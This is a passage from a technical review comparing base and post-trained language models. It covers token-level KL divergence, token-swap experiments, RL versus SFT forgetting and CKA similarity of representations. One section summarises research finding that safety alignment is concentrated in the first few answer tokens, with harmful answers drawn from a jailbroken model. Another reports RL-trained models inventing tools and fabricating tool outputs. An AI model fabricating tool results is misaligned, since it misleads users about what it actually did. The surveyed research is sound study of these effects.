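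*Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares one Llama model's choices on mathematics problems with and without the reference solution in its prompt. The weights were identical, but the first choices agreed at only 93.1% of positions on the easiest problems and 90.8% on the hardest. RL seems to have changed the model's choices no more than a helpful prompt can, although the comparison is rough because the texts and models differ from those in the table.

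All these comparisons use text that the post-trained model (or the model with the solution) wrote. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) instead had base models answer problems from the MATH-500 set and recorded which token an RL-trained version would have chosen at each position. In four pairs of models, the RL version preferred a different token at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions.

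Where the two models' choices differed, the post-trained model's preferred token was typically the base model's second choice. By Akgül and colleagues' own figures, about 1% to 3% of these tokens fell outside the base model's top five, although they write that none did. The base model was also much less certain at these positions, with entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads probability across tokens) 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere.

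### Counting changes in probability

Divergence measures such as KL also count changes in probability that leave the ranking of tokens unchanged. KL has no upper limit, so a few tokens can dominate an average. In *RAST* (2025), which transfers reasoning from a small model to a larger base model, KL reached 837.9 at words such as "check" but usually stayed below 1 at ordinary tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It compares each of the two distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

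JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The result is the same whichever model comes first, and it lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69 nats). For the "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" example it is 0.103. Meng and colleagues treat values above 0.1 as high, so this change would barely count as high, although the most likely word stays the same.

Researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models that other teams had trained from it using RL. SimpleRL used GRPO with fairly tight limits on each update. DAPO dropped the penalty for moving away from the base model and let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Each RL model answered AIME 2024 problems, and the researchers compared its next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

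Part of this agreement comes from how Meng and colleagues calculated the divergence. Before comparing two distributions, they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, as they had when generating the answers. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.70 and the other gives it 0.99, both distributions are left with only that token, and the divergence is exactly zero. When they repeated the analysis on AIME 2025 with estimates of the full distributions, most positions still showed almost no change.

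On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where it formats the result and stops. Individual answers varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also changed some confident ones. The word itself did not reliably predict the size of the change. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most of its appearances showed little divergence.

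Even at high-divergence positions, the RL model's first choice was rarely a token that the base model had given a low probability. It matched the base model's first choice about 30% of the time. It was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare choices may still matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, made more of them.

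SFT spread its changes much more widely than DAPO. The SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B was trained on 42,000 examples, mostly of another model's reasoning, judging by the dataset's name. It had more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model and higher divergence throughout the answer, and more of its new first choices came from outside the base model's top three. As in the team's weight comparison, the two models differed in training data as well as method.

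### Swapping a few tokens

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed positions matter by generating answers with both models. The base model generated each token unless the divergence exceeded a small threshold, in which case the RL model supplied the token and the base model continued from the altered text. They also ran the reverse experiment, inserting base-model tokens into the RL model's answers.

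| Test and RL model | RL tokens put into base answers | Base accuracy | Base tokens put into RL answers | RL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 3.9% (38 per answer) | 8% to over 25% | 5.0% (29) | 26% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 7.8% (280) | 8% to over 44% | 10.1% (173) | 45% to under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 1.5% (13) | 5% to over 14% | 4.7% (31) | 13% to under 4% |
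| AIME 2025, DAPO | 6.5% (230) | 5% to over 33% | 9.9% (181) | 32% to under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's tripled its accuracy, and replacing a similar share of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removed the entire gain. With the stronger DAPO model, the required share was about 8% in one direction and 10% in the other. These shares exclude swaps where both models picked the same token. When those are included, SimpleRL supplied 7.6% of the tokens on AIME 2024 and DAPO supplied 11.9%.

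Accuracy rose or fell steadily as the researchers allowed more swaps per answer. Even the first few swaps made a difference, and no single one was decisive. Many replacements looked harmless, because a human reader would consider the new token just as good as the original.

Some of the recovery is built into the method. The mixed model uses the RL model's probabilities wherever they differ from the base model's by more than a set threshold, so with a low enough threshold it must perform about as well as the RL model. Akgül and colleagues ran a similar test in which both models always chose their most likely token. Replacing every token on which the models disagree then reproduces the RL model's answer word for word, so the perfect recovery they report was guaranteed. The informative result in both experiments is the small number of tokens that had to be replaced.

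Akgül and colleagues also tried replacing the base model's token with a random alternative from its top 20, which gave no improvement. They then used the RL model's token wherever the base model was uncertain, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This matched the RL model's accuracy for one 7-billion-parameter pair and improved on the base model in the other three pairs. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to where to replace its tokens, but the replacements have to come from the RL model.

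The share of tokens that matters may be larger when the two models are further apart. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) finds that, for Qwen3-0.6B, a base model and a reasoning model disagree mainly on about 8% of tokens. Many of these tokens relate to planning.

### What one opening word can do

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used swapping to separate the effect of an answer's first word from the effect of later choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL and no SFT, then tested several ways of changing the base model's answers to 120 AIME problems.

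| Method | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own first choice wherever the two models' first choices differ | 14.7% |
| RL model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differ | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

The RL model typically began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings varied. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" produced about 35% of the gain from RL. Using the RL model's token wherever the two models disagreed, which was about 4% of all tokens, produced about 90% of the gain. Making the base model choose its own most likely token at these positions did not reproduce the benefit (third row), and neither did simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait".

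These swaps have such large effects because the model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including the replaced ones. With about 4% of its tokens replaced, the base model wrote answers averaging 6,217 tokens instead of 3,248, close to the RL model's 6,504. It still chose the rest of the tokens itself, but while following a different line of reasoning. Two models can therefore disagree on few tokens and still write very different answers.

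RL also had effects that do not appear in the models' first choices. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues allowed 256 attempts at each problem, the mixed model solved 67.5% of the problems at least once and the RL model solved 61.4%. The mixed model always took the RL model's first choice where the base and RL models' first choices differed, so its greater variety must have come from the other positions. There, RL had probably made the model more confident in choices it shared with the base.

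### Safety training and the first few words

On harmful requests, base and chat models differ most at the start of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo model. They fed these answers to base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and calculated KL(chat || base) at each token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

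Llama 2's chat model began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. When Qi, Panda and colleagues started the base models' answers with a similar phrase, "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

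The KL measurements were made on harmful answers that the chat models would almost never write themselves. The low values later in these answers mean that once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model does. The measurements do not cover the later parts of the chat model's own refusals.

Part of the early peak may also be unrelated to safety. Lin and colleagues saw differences fade during ordinary chat answers, and Meng and colleagues found the largest average changes near the start of mathematics answers. As an answer grows, both models predict from more shared text, which would bring their predictions closer on any subject.

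In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared harmful requests with harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 nats at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later. They also counted "base-favored tokens", tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does.

| Position in answer | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
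|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the 15th token on | 35 | 25 |

Bach and colleagues interpret base-favored tokens as base-model preferences that safety training failed to remove, and conclude that the training is incomplete for later parts of the answer. But a token is base-favored if the chat model gives it less probability than the base model does, so the number of these tokens could equally reflect how much post-training changed the model. Some tokens must be base-favored whenever the two models' probabilities differ, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. Most of the base-favored tokens they found were punctuation, formatting and common words, with little obvious connection to harm.

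Bach and colleagues describe comparing the Llama 3.1 8B base model with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which comes from an earlier release. If that description is right, their counts include differences between the two releases as well as the effects of post-training. The higher counts on harmful requests still suggest that the two models differ more on those requests than on harmless ones, both early and late in the answer.

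Developers can train models so that the difference lasts further into the answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained reasoning models to reason about safety and measured KL(aligned || base) at each position. The KL stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. KL alone cannot distinguish safer decisions from a new style of reasoning about them.

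## Why does reinforcement learning stay closer to the base than supervised fine-tuning?

In most of the comparisons so far, RL changed a model less than SFT did, but differences in data and learning rates left the cause unclear. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues made a more careful comparison and also measured catastrophic forgetting, the loss of a model's earlier abilities during new training.

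One team argues that RL stays closer to the base because it trains a model on its own answers, and so tends to reach a solution close to where it started. Other teams have mostly confirmed that RL forgets less, but they disagree about the cause, and one has found that carefully tuned SFT can forget just as little.

### One task, two ways of learning it

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct separately on math problems, chemistry questions and using software tools. SFT and RL used the same prompts. DeepSeek R1 wrote the example answers for SFT in math, and GPT-4o wrote them in chemistry. RL rewarded only correct answers and had no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective favoured staying close to the starting model.

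They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the old tests barely changed, while the SFT models lost more of their old abilities as they improved, most sharply in math. The learning rates overlapped, at 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL, so a much lower learning rate for RL cannot explain the gap here, though it might in many released models.

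The same pattern appeared in OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It learned to pick up a can either by copying another robot model's successful attempts or through RL on its own attempts. RL damaged its ability to open and close drawers less than copying did.

### Which kind of change predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy problem to study what determines forgetting, because the study needed far more training runs than is practical with language models. They first trained a small three-layer network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothes. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

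Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, just as a question can have many correct answers that are worded differently. RL rewarded every correct label equally, while SFT trained the model to copy particular ones. In one version of SFT, the label was 0 for all even digits and 1 for all odd digits. In another, the labels varied between two even digits for even numbers and two odd digits for odd numbers.

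The researchers fitted a curve relating each measure of change to forgetting, using about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved during training. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve accounts for.

| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
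| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights, weighted by their effect on the old task (Fisher) | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the change | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |

Changes in weights and activations predicted forgetting poorly. Some networks forgot little after a large change in weights, while others forgot a lot after a small one. When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, RL and both SFT versions fell on a single curve. Shenfeld and colleagues call this relationship an empirical forgetting law, in which the forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much performance the model loses on other tasks. The fit was weaker in their language models, with an R² of 0.71, which they attribute to noise in the estimates.

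The paper states that no other measure came close to forward KL, but reverse KL did almost as well. The table is therefore stronger evidence for preferring KL to weight distance than for preferring forward KL to reverse KL. It also covers only the toy task. Each setting has its own curve, so a KL of 1 nat in one experiment does not tell us how large the loss will be in another.

### The closest policy that solves the task

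The theoretical argument starts from a simple way to improve a model, which is to sample answers, discard the wrong ones and keep the rest in their original proportions. If the starting model is right 20% of the time, this makes each right answer five times as likely. The log-ratio is then ln 5 for every answer the new model can give, so the reverse KL is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that is always right has a smaller reverse KL from the starting model.

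Imitating a teacher can move the model much further from where it started. Suppose SFT makes the model always give one 200-token answer, and the starting model gave each of its tokens a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then had a probability of 0.8²⁰⁰, so the reverse KL is 200 × ln(1/0.8), or about 45 nats. The teacher's answer may differ from the model's own correct answers only in wording.

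Some of that distance comes from always giving the same answer, whoever wrote it. Training a model to repeat one of its own long answers word for word could also move it dozens of nats from where it started. The 1.6-nat solution stays close to the starting model because it keeps the full variety of right answers, which real RL often narrows.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) argues that a simple one-token classifier trained with SFT also learns the teacher's preferences among equally correct answers, even when every training example is correct. This can disturb what the classifier learned earlier.

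Shenfeld and colleagues describe RL as repeating two steps. The first finds the closest policy that gives only right answers, and the second moves the model towards that policy. Their theorem says this process converges to the always-right policy with the smallest reverse KL from the start, under several conditions:

- The set of possible answers is finite, and each answer is simply right or wrong.
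- The model belongs to an exponential family, a class of distributions with a convenient geometry.
- The family contains a policy that is always right.
- The second step is exact each time, or its errors add up to a finite total.

Neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Taken literally, the theorem's conditions also conflict, because the proof assumes that the model gives every answer some probability, but a policy that is always right must give wrong answers zero probability. The theorem can therefore only describe a limit that training approaches.

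It also minimises reverse KL, whereas the forgetting law uses forward KL. In the example, removing every wrong answer makes forward KL infinite. If the trained model is still wrong 1% of the time, the minimum reverse KL is about 1.5 nats and the minimum forward KL is about 3.2.

A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows how the two ideas fit together. Let z be the starting model's success rate and α the trained model's. Then:

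forward KL = z · log(z/α) + (1−z) · log((1−z)/(1−α)) + z · KL_right + (1−z) · KL_wrong

KL_right and KL_wrong compare how the base and trained models divide their probability among right answers and among wrong answers. The first two terms depend only on the success rates, so they are the same for SFT and RL models with the same success rate. The other two terms are zero if training keeps the base model's proportions within each group, and larger if the model learns to imitate a teacher that divides its probability differently. If the base model is right 20% of the time, KL_wrong has four times the weight of KL_right, so forward KL depends heavily on wrong answers that the trained model will rarely give.

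### Fresh answers or negative examples?

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Either difference could explain RL's smaller KL. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to separate the effects of the two on the chemistry task.

| | Learns only from right answers | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
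| Answers from outside | SFT | SimPO |

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two methods that trained on the current model's answers, kept more of the model's earlier abilities and had smaller KL from the base at the same accuracy. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, although it only does SFT on the model's latest correct answers. SimPO, a form of preference optimisation that also trains on incorrect answers, behaved much like SFT, so negative examples made little difference.

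In the toy task, SFT forgot less than RL when the researchers used "oracle" labels, which they calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL from the starting network. Another network trained with SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. SFT therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting if its examples lead to a nearby solution. But nobody can calculate oracle answers for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers.

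Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in larger experiments. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. Each cell shows the points gained on the new task, then the average points lost on other tasks. A negative loss is an improvement.

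| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
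| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Unlike GRPO, the simpler RL algorithm REINFORCE does not compare each answer with the average of its group. Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot little, so the group comparison cannot be the main reason RL preserves old abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

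In their most informative test, Chen and colleagues used SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, sampled once before training. This caused severe forgetting, with a loss of 34.6 points when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, even though the target policy is the same as in the 1.6-nat example and one would therefore expect little forgetting. When they sampled fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

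Training on a fixed set of the model's own answers moves it further from the base than training on fresh ones, probably because the fixed set contains only a few of its possible answers and training keeps pulling it towards those few. Fresh answers change as the model does. The source of the training answers and how recently the model wrote them therefore matter more than whether the method is called SFT or RL.

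### One mode or several

Chen and colleagues instead explain the gap by the shape of the distribution the model has to learn. Relative to the ideal policy for the task, SFT is mode-covering, while RL with a KL penalty is mode-seeking and tends to settle on one peak, or mode. This might seem to make RL worse at keeping old behaviour, since it could abandon the old mode for the new one.

One test of this used simple bell curves, with an old mode standing for existing knowledge and a new mode for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to stretch or move to reach the new mode. By the time it covered 90% of the new mode, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and RL had lost 0.70, so SFT preserved slightly more of the old mode.

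When the model had two bell curves, RL moved one towards the new task and barely moved the other. SFT shifted probability away from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues consider the two-curve case more realistic because language models can produce many kinds of answers.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a version of this result. Let β be the share of probability the model gives to its old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours do not overlap, the loss for SFT on new data alone includes the term −log(1−β). This term is 1.39 nats at β = 0.75 and reaches zero only when β does. Fully minimising the loss would therefore erase the old behaviour, even in a model that represents it correctly.

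In their analysis, the RL target is a mixture that already includes the old behaviour, so the best solution keeps it. Part of the contrast with SFT therefore comes from the assumptions, because SFT would also keep a share λ of the old behaviour if old examples made up a share λ of its data. The RL target also depends on a KL penalty, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not use and Chen and colleagues found mostly unnecessary. Both bell-curve models make old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, but a language model can often use the prompt to determine which behaviour is needed.

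### When there is nothing left to learn

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which also accepts images, on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, SFT reduced the score from 47.5 to 30.6, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3.

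Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO skipping some prompts. If all the sampled answers to a prompt score the same, none is above or below average, and the prompt produces no update. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the given answer even when the model already does well or the problem is far too hard for it. They describe this explanation as empirically motivated rather than proved.

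REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce also cause little forgetting, which counts against a special role for GRPO's scoring. But the scoring explanation is compatible with the on-policy one when we consider the average update. Suppose a model gets every answer right, and training raises the probability of each answer it samples. Because the model samples answers in proportion to their current probabilities, the updates cancel on average. On-policy training therefore has no overall direction once rewards stop varying, even without GRPO's comparison. Updates on a teacher's answers, or on the model's own old answers, do not cancel like this.

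Some of the gap that Lai and colleagues measured may have simpler causes. Their SFT learning rate was ten times the RL rate. The model also learned less with RL on some tasks, which may explain part of why it changed less. On questions about medical images, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO and to 62.2% with SFT.

### Supervised training with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the claim that avoiding forgetting requires on-policy data. They revisited the setting in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, lowering the learning rate and batch size made SFT score 1.0 point lower on the new task but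 9.3 points higher on the old ones.

Researchers often choose the settings that score best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues show that this can select a model that has forgotten a great deal for a tiny gain. They tuned SFT both to perform well on the new task and to limit forgetting, and compared it with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that can see the example answer guides the model as it writes its own answer.

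| New task | SFT: gained / lost | Self-distillation: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On tool use, the two methods gained the same 28.5 points and both caused little forgetting. Self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam, and it tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe. So on-policy data seems helpful but not strictly necessary for avoiding forgetting.

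This does not fully settle the disagreement with *RL's Razor*, which found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL across a range of settings. That study used a smaller model, and its lowest SFT learning rate was 10⁻⁵. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower rate for SFT on the model's own answers and found that it reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy. Joshi and colleagues made only a limited comparison with RL.

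Their results also do not contradict the forgetting law, since gentler SFT may end closer to the starting model in KL. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the training loss distinguished their runs that forgot from those that did not. This agrees with the toy task, where weight distance also predicted forgetting poorly.

### Where KL and forgetting come apart

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did, with a correlation of 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. This correlation combines very different tasks, and whole-answer KL tends to grow with the length of the answer. For example, after GRPO on Countdown, a Qwen model had a KL of 34.9 nats and lost only 0.9 points on other tasks. After SFT on its own answers for general knowledge, the same model had a KL of 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points.

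Comparing methods within each task avoids most of this problem. In all six combinations of model and task with published figures, GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six, the kind of SFT with the larger KL had less forgetting than the other kind. In these data, KL separates RL from SFT well but does not reliably show which of two SFT runs has less forgetting.

Other results from 2026 are also mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models trained on grade-school math lost more of their safety and helpfulness as their KL from the starting model grew. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) instead measured drift by comparing models' written answers. An SFT model and a model trained by on-policy distillation had drifted almost equally far, at 0.01093 and 0.01092, but the SFT model kept 83% of its old performance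 and the distilled model kept 95%.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report an apparent counterexample in the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shenfeld and colleagues used. Their RL model kept more of its old abilities than their SFT model despite a larger KL. However, they measured KL on the old tasks, while the law concerns KL on the new task. Their RL model had also gone through SFT first, so the experiment does not compare RL and SFT from the same starting point.

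Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that if K is the whole-answer forward KL on an old task, accuracy on that task can change by at most √(K/2). A KL of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points, while at 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. KL on the new task does not give this guarantee. It can predict forgetting only to the extent that changes on the new task carry over to old ones, but developers can measure it without listing everything the model could do before.

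### Several new tasks in a row

Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for at most two passes through the data, and Chen and colleagues usually did the same. Both taught one new task at a time, and neither ran RL on a language model larger than 8 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues say it is unknown whether the forgetting law holds for the largest models. All these runs started from post-trained models rather than base models.

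Luo and colleagues ran a harder test, training Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent image-reasoning tasks in sequence. The tasks covered medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

| Training | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five | General tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |

The model scored 59.5 on the general tests before training. RL caused about half as much forgetting as SFT on the five tasks, but the model still lost nearly 11 points, far more than the 2.3 that Lai and colleagues reported. Adding a KL penalty on the current task reduced the drop to 6.5 points for this model but did not help consistently at other sizes.

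Luo and colleagues suspect the earlier tasks were too easy to retain. Lai and colleagues had used datasets released two to seven years before their model, so similar material may have been in its pretraining data. The bell-curve simulations by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this, because RL began to cause forgetting too when they moved the new task further from anything the model already did.

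## How similar are the internal representations before and after?

A language model uses its weights to compute activations, the vectors that each layer produces for every token, and these determine its choice of word. Some researchers compare two models' activations by calculating one similarity score per layer, while others look for individual concepts that only one of the models represents. The scores are usually high, but some of the differences in concepts have large effects on behaviour.

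### Centered kernel alignment

The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It takes four steps:

1. Give both models the same inputs and record one activation vector per input at a chosen layer. These vectors are the rows of a matrix, X for the base model and Y for the post-trained one.
2. Subtract the average from each column, so that only differences between inputs remain.
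3. For each model, make a table of dot products showing how similar every input is to every other input.
4. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between them.

With Frobenius norms, this works out as:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

A CKA score of 1 means the two models arrange the inputs in the same way, and 0 means their arrangements have no linear relationship. CKA ignores any rotation or uniform scaling of the activations. This is often an advantage, because shuffling a layer's hidden units makes its weights look unrelated to the original ones but leaves CKA at exactly 1.

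CKA also gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer's activations vary in 100 independent directions, one with a variance of 100 and the others with a variance of 1 each. If post-training replaced the 99 weaker directions with unrelated ones of equal variance, CKA would still be 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99, even though those directions accounted for about half of the total variance.

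A high CKA score can also have little to do with what the models learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared instruction-tuned models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while the trained models averaged 0.612. Pairs of trained models were more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). The study compared separately developed models rather than a base model and its post-trained version, but the results show why a CKA of 0.9 is hard to interpret without a baseline.

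### Reinforcement learning and imaginary tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used CKA to study an unwanted side effect of RL. They gave models tasks, such as looking up a restaurant's address, without the tool they required. They counted a model as hallucinating if it invented the tool or made up the tool's output instead of saying it could not help.

In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began to hallucinate tools more often after RL on grade-school mathematics, although the training included no tools. CKA between the model before and after this training stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. The starting model was already post-trained, so the comparison leaves out its earlier change from the base model.

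A CKA below 0.75 is surprisingly low for a method that usually moves the weights by less than 1%, and the choice of inputs may partly explain it. CKA removes whatever all the inputs have in common. If the tool requests resembled each other more than the mathematics problems did, less variation would remain after that step, and the same amount of change in the activations would lower the score further. A comparison with ordinary requests of similar length and format would help show whether the drift is related to tools.

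Yin and colleagues also trained the same starting model with RL on using tools. In one analysis, CKA on tool problems fell smoothly with depth, both in the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Some of the difference should accumulate with depth, because each layer works on activations that earlier layers have already changed. But in a second analysis, apparently of the same two models on the same kind of problem, CKA dropped sharply within the first few layers, to between 0.86 and 0.88. It dropped similarly there on mathematics problems, so the model had also changed on a kind of input it was not trained on.

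The model's behaviour changed far more than one would expect from these scores. Its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when no tool was available, and from 54.7% to 100% when only an irrelevant tool was available. Yin and colleagues trained another version with the same data and rewards but without a reasoning step before each tool call, and its rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. They report CKA only for the version with the reasoning step, so nobody knows whether the other version's activations drifted less.

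Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. The classifiers did best in the residual stream from about layer 20 of 28 onwards, where they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were not the layers that drifted most after the mathematics training.

### Facts and truth

A more specific test is to find where a model represents something and check whether post-training has moved it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this for facts, truthfulness and refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with the developer's finished chat model (Instruct) and with a separate SFT model trained from the same base.

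To locate facts, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They asked a model whether the false statement was true or false, then replaced the activation vector at one layer and one token with the vector from the true statement. If this moved the model's answer towards "TRUE", that position carried some of the relevant knowledge. Repeating the test at every position produced a map of where the knowledge was.

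Across seven sets of statements, correlations between the base and Instruct maps ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 for Llama and from 0.984 to 0.999 for Mistral. The SFT models gave similar results, except on one set of negated statements, where Mistral's SFT model performed too badly for the test to work.

These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which makes most positions match automatically. The maps still differed by up to 0.5 at single positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The important positions were the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. A separately pretrained model might have produced a similar map, because any model of this kind has to move information about the city from its name to the end of the prompt.

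Swapping activations between models is more informative. Vectors from the base model almost always worked when the researchers inserted them into the post-trained model, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The post-trained model could still use the old representations of these facts, but post-training had added something that the base model could not use.

To find a direction for truthfulness, Du and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. The directions in the base, SFT and Instruct models were very similar. They then used each direction to classify statements on topics they had not used to calculate it. On the Instruct version of Llama, the base model's direction classified between 80.9% and 98.9% of statements correctly, depending on the topic, and the Instruct model's own direction classified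 between 82.5% and 98.8% correctly. The two differed by no more than four percentage points on any topic, and the base direction was more accurate on three of the six.

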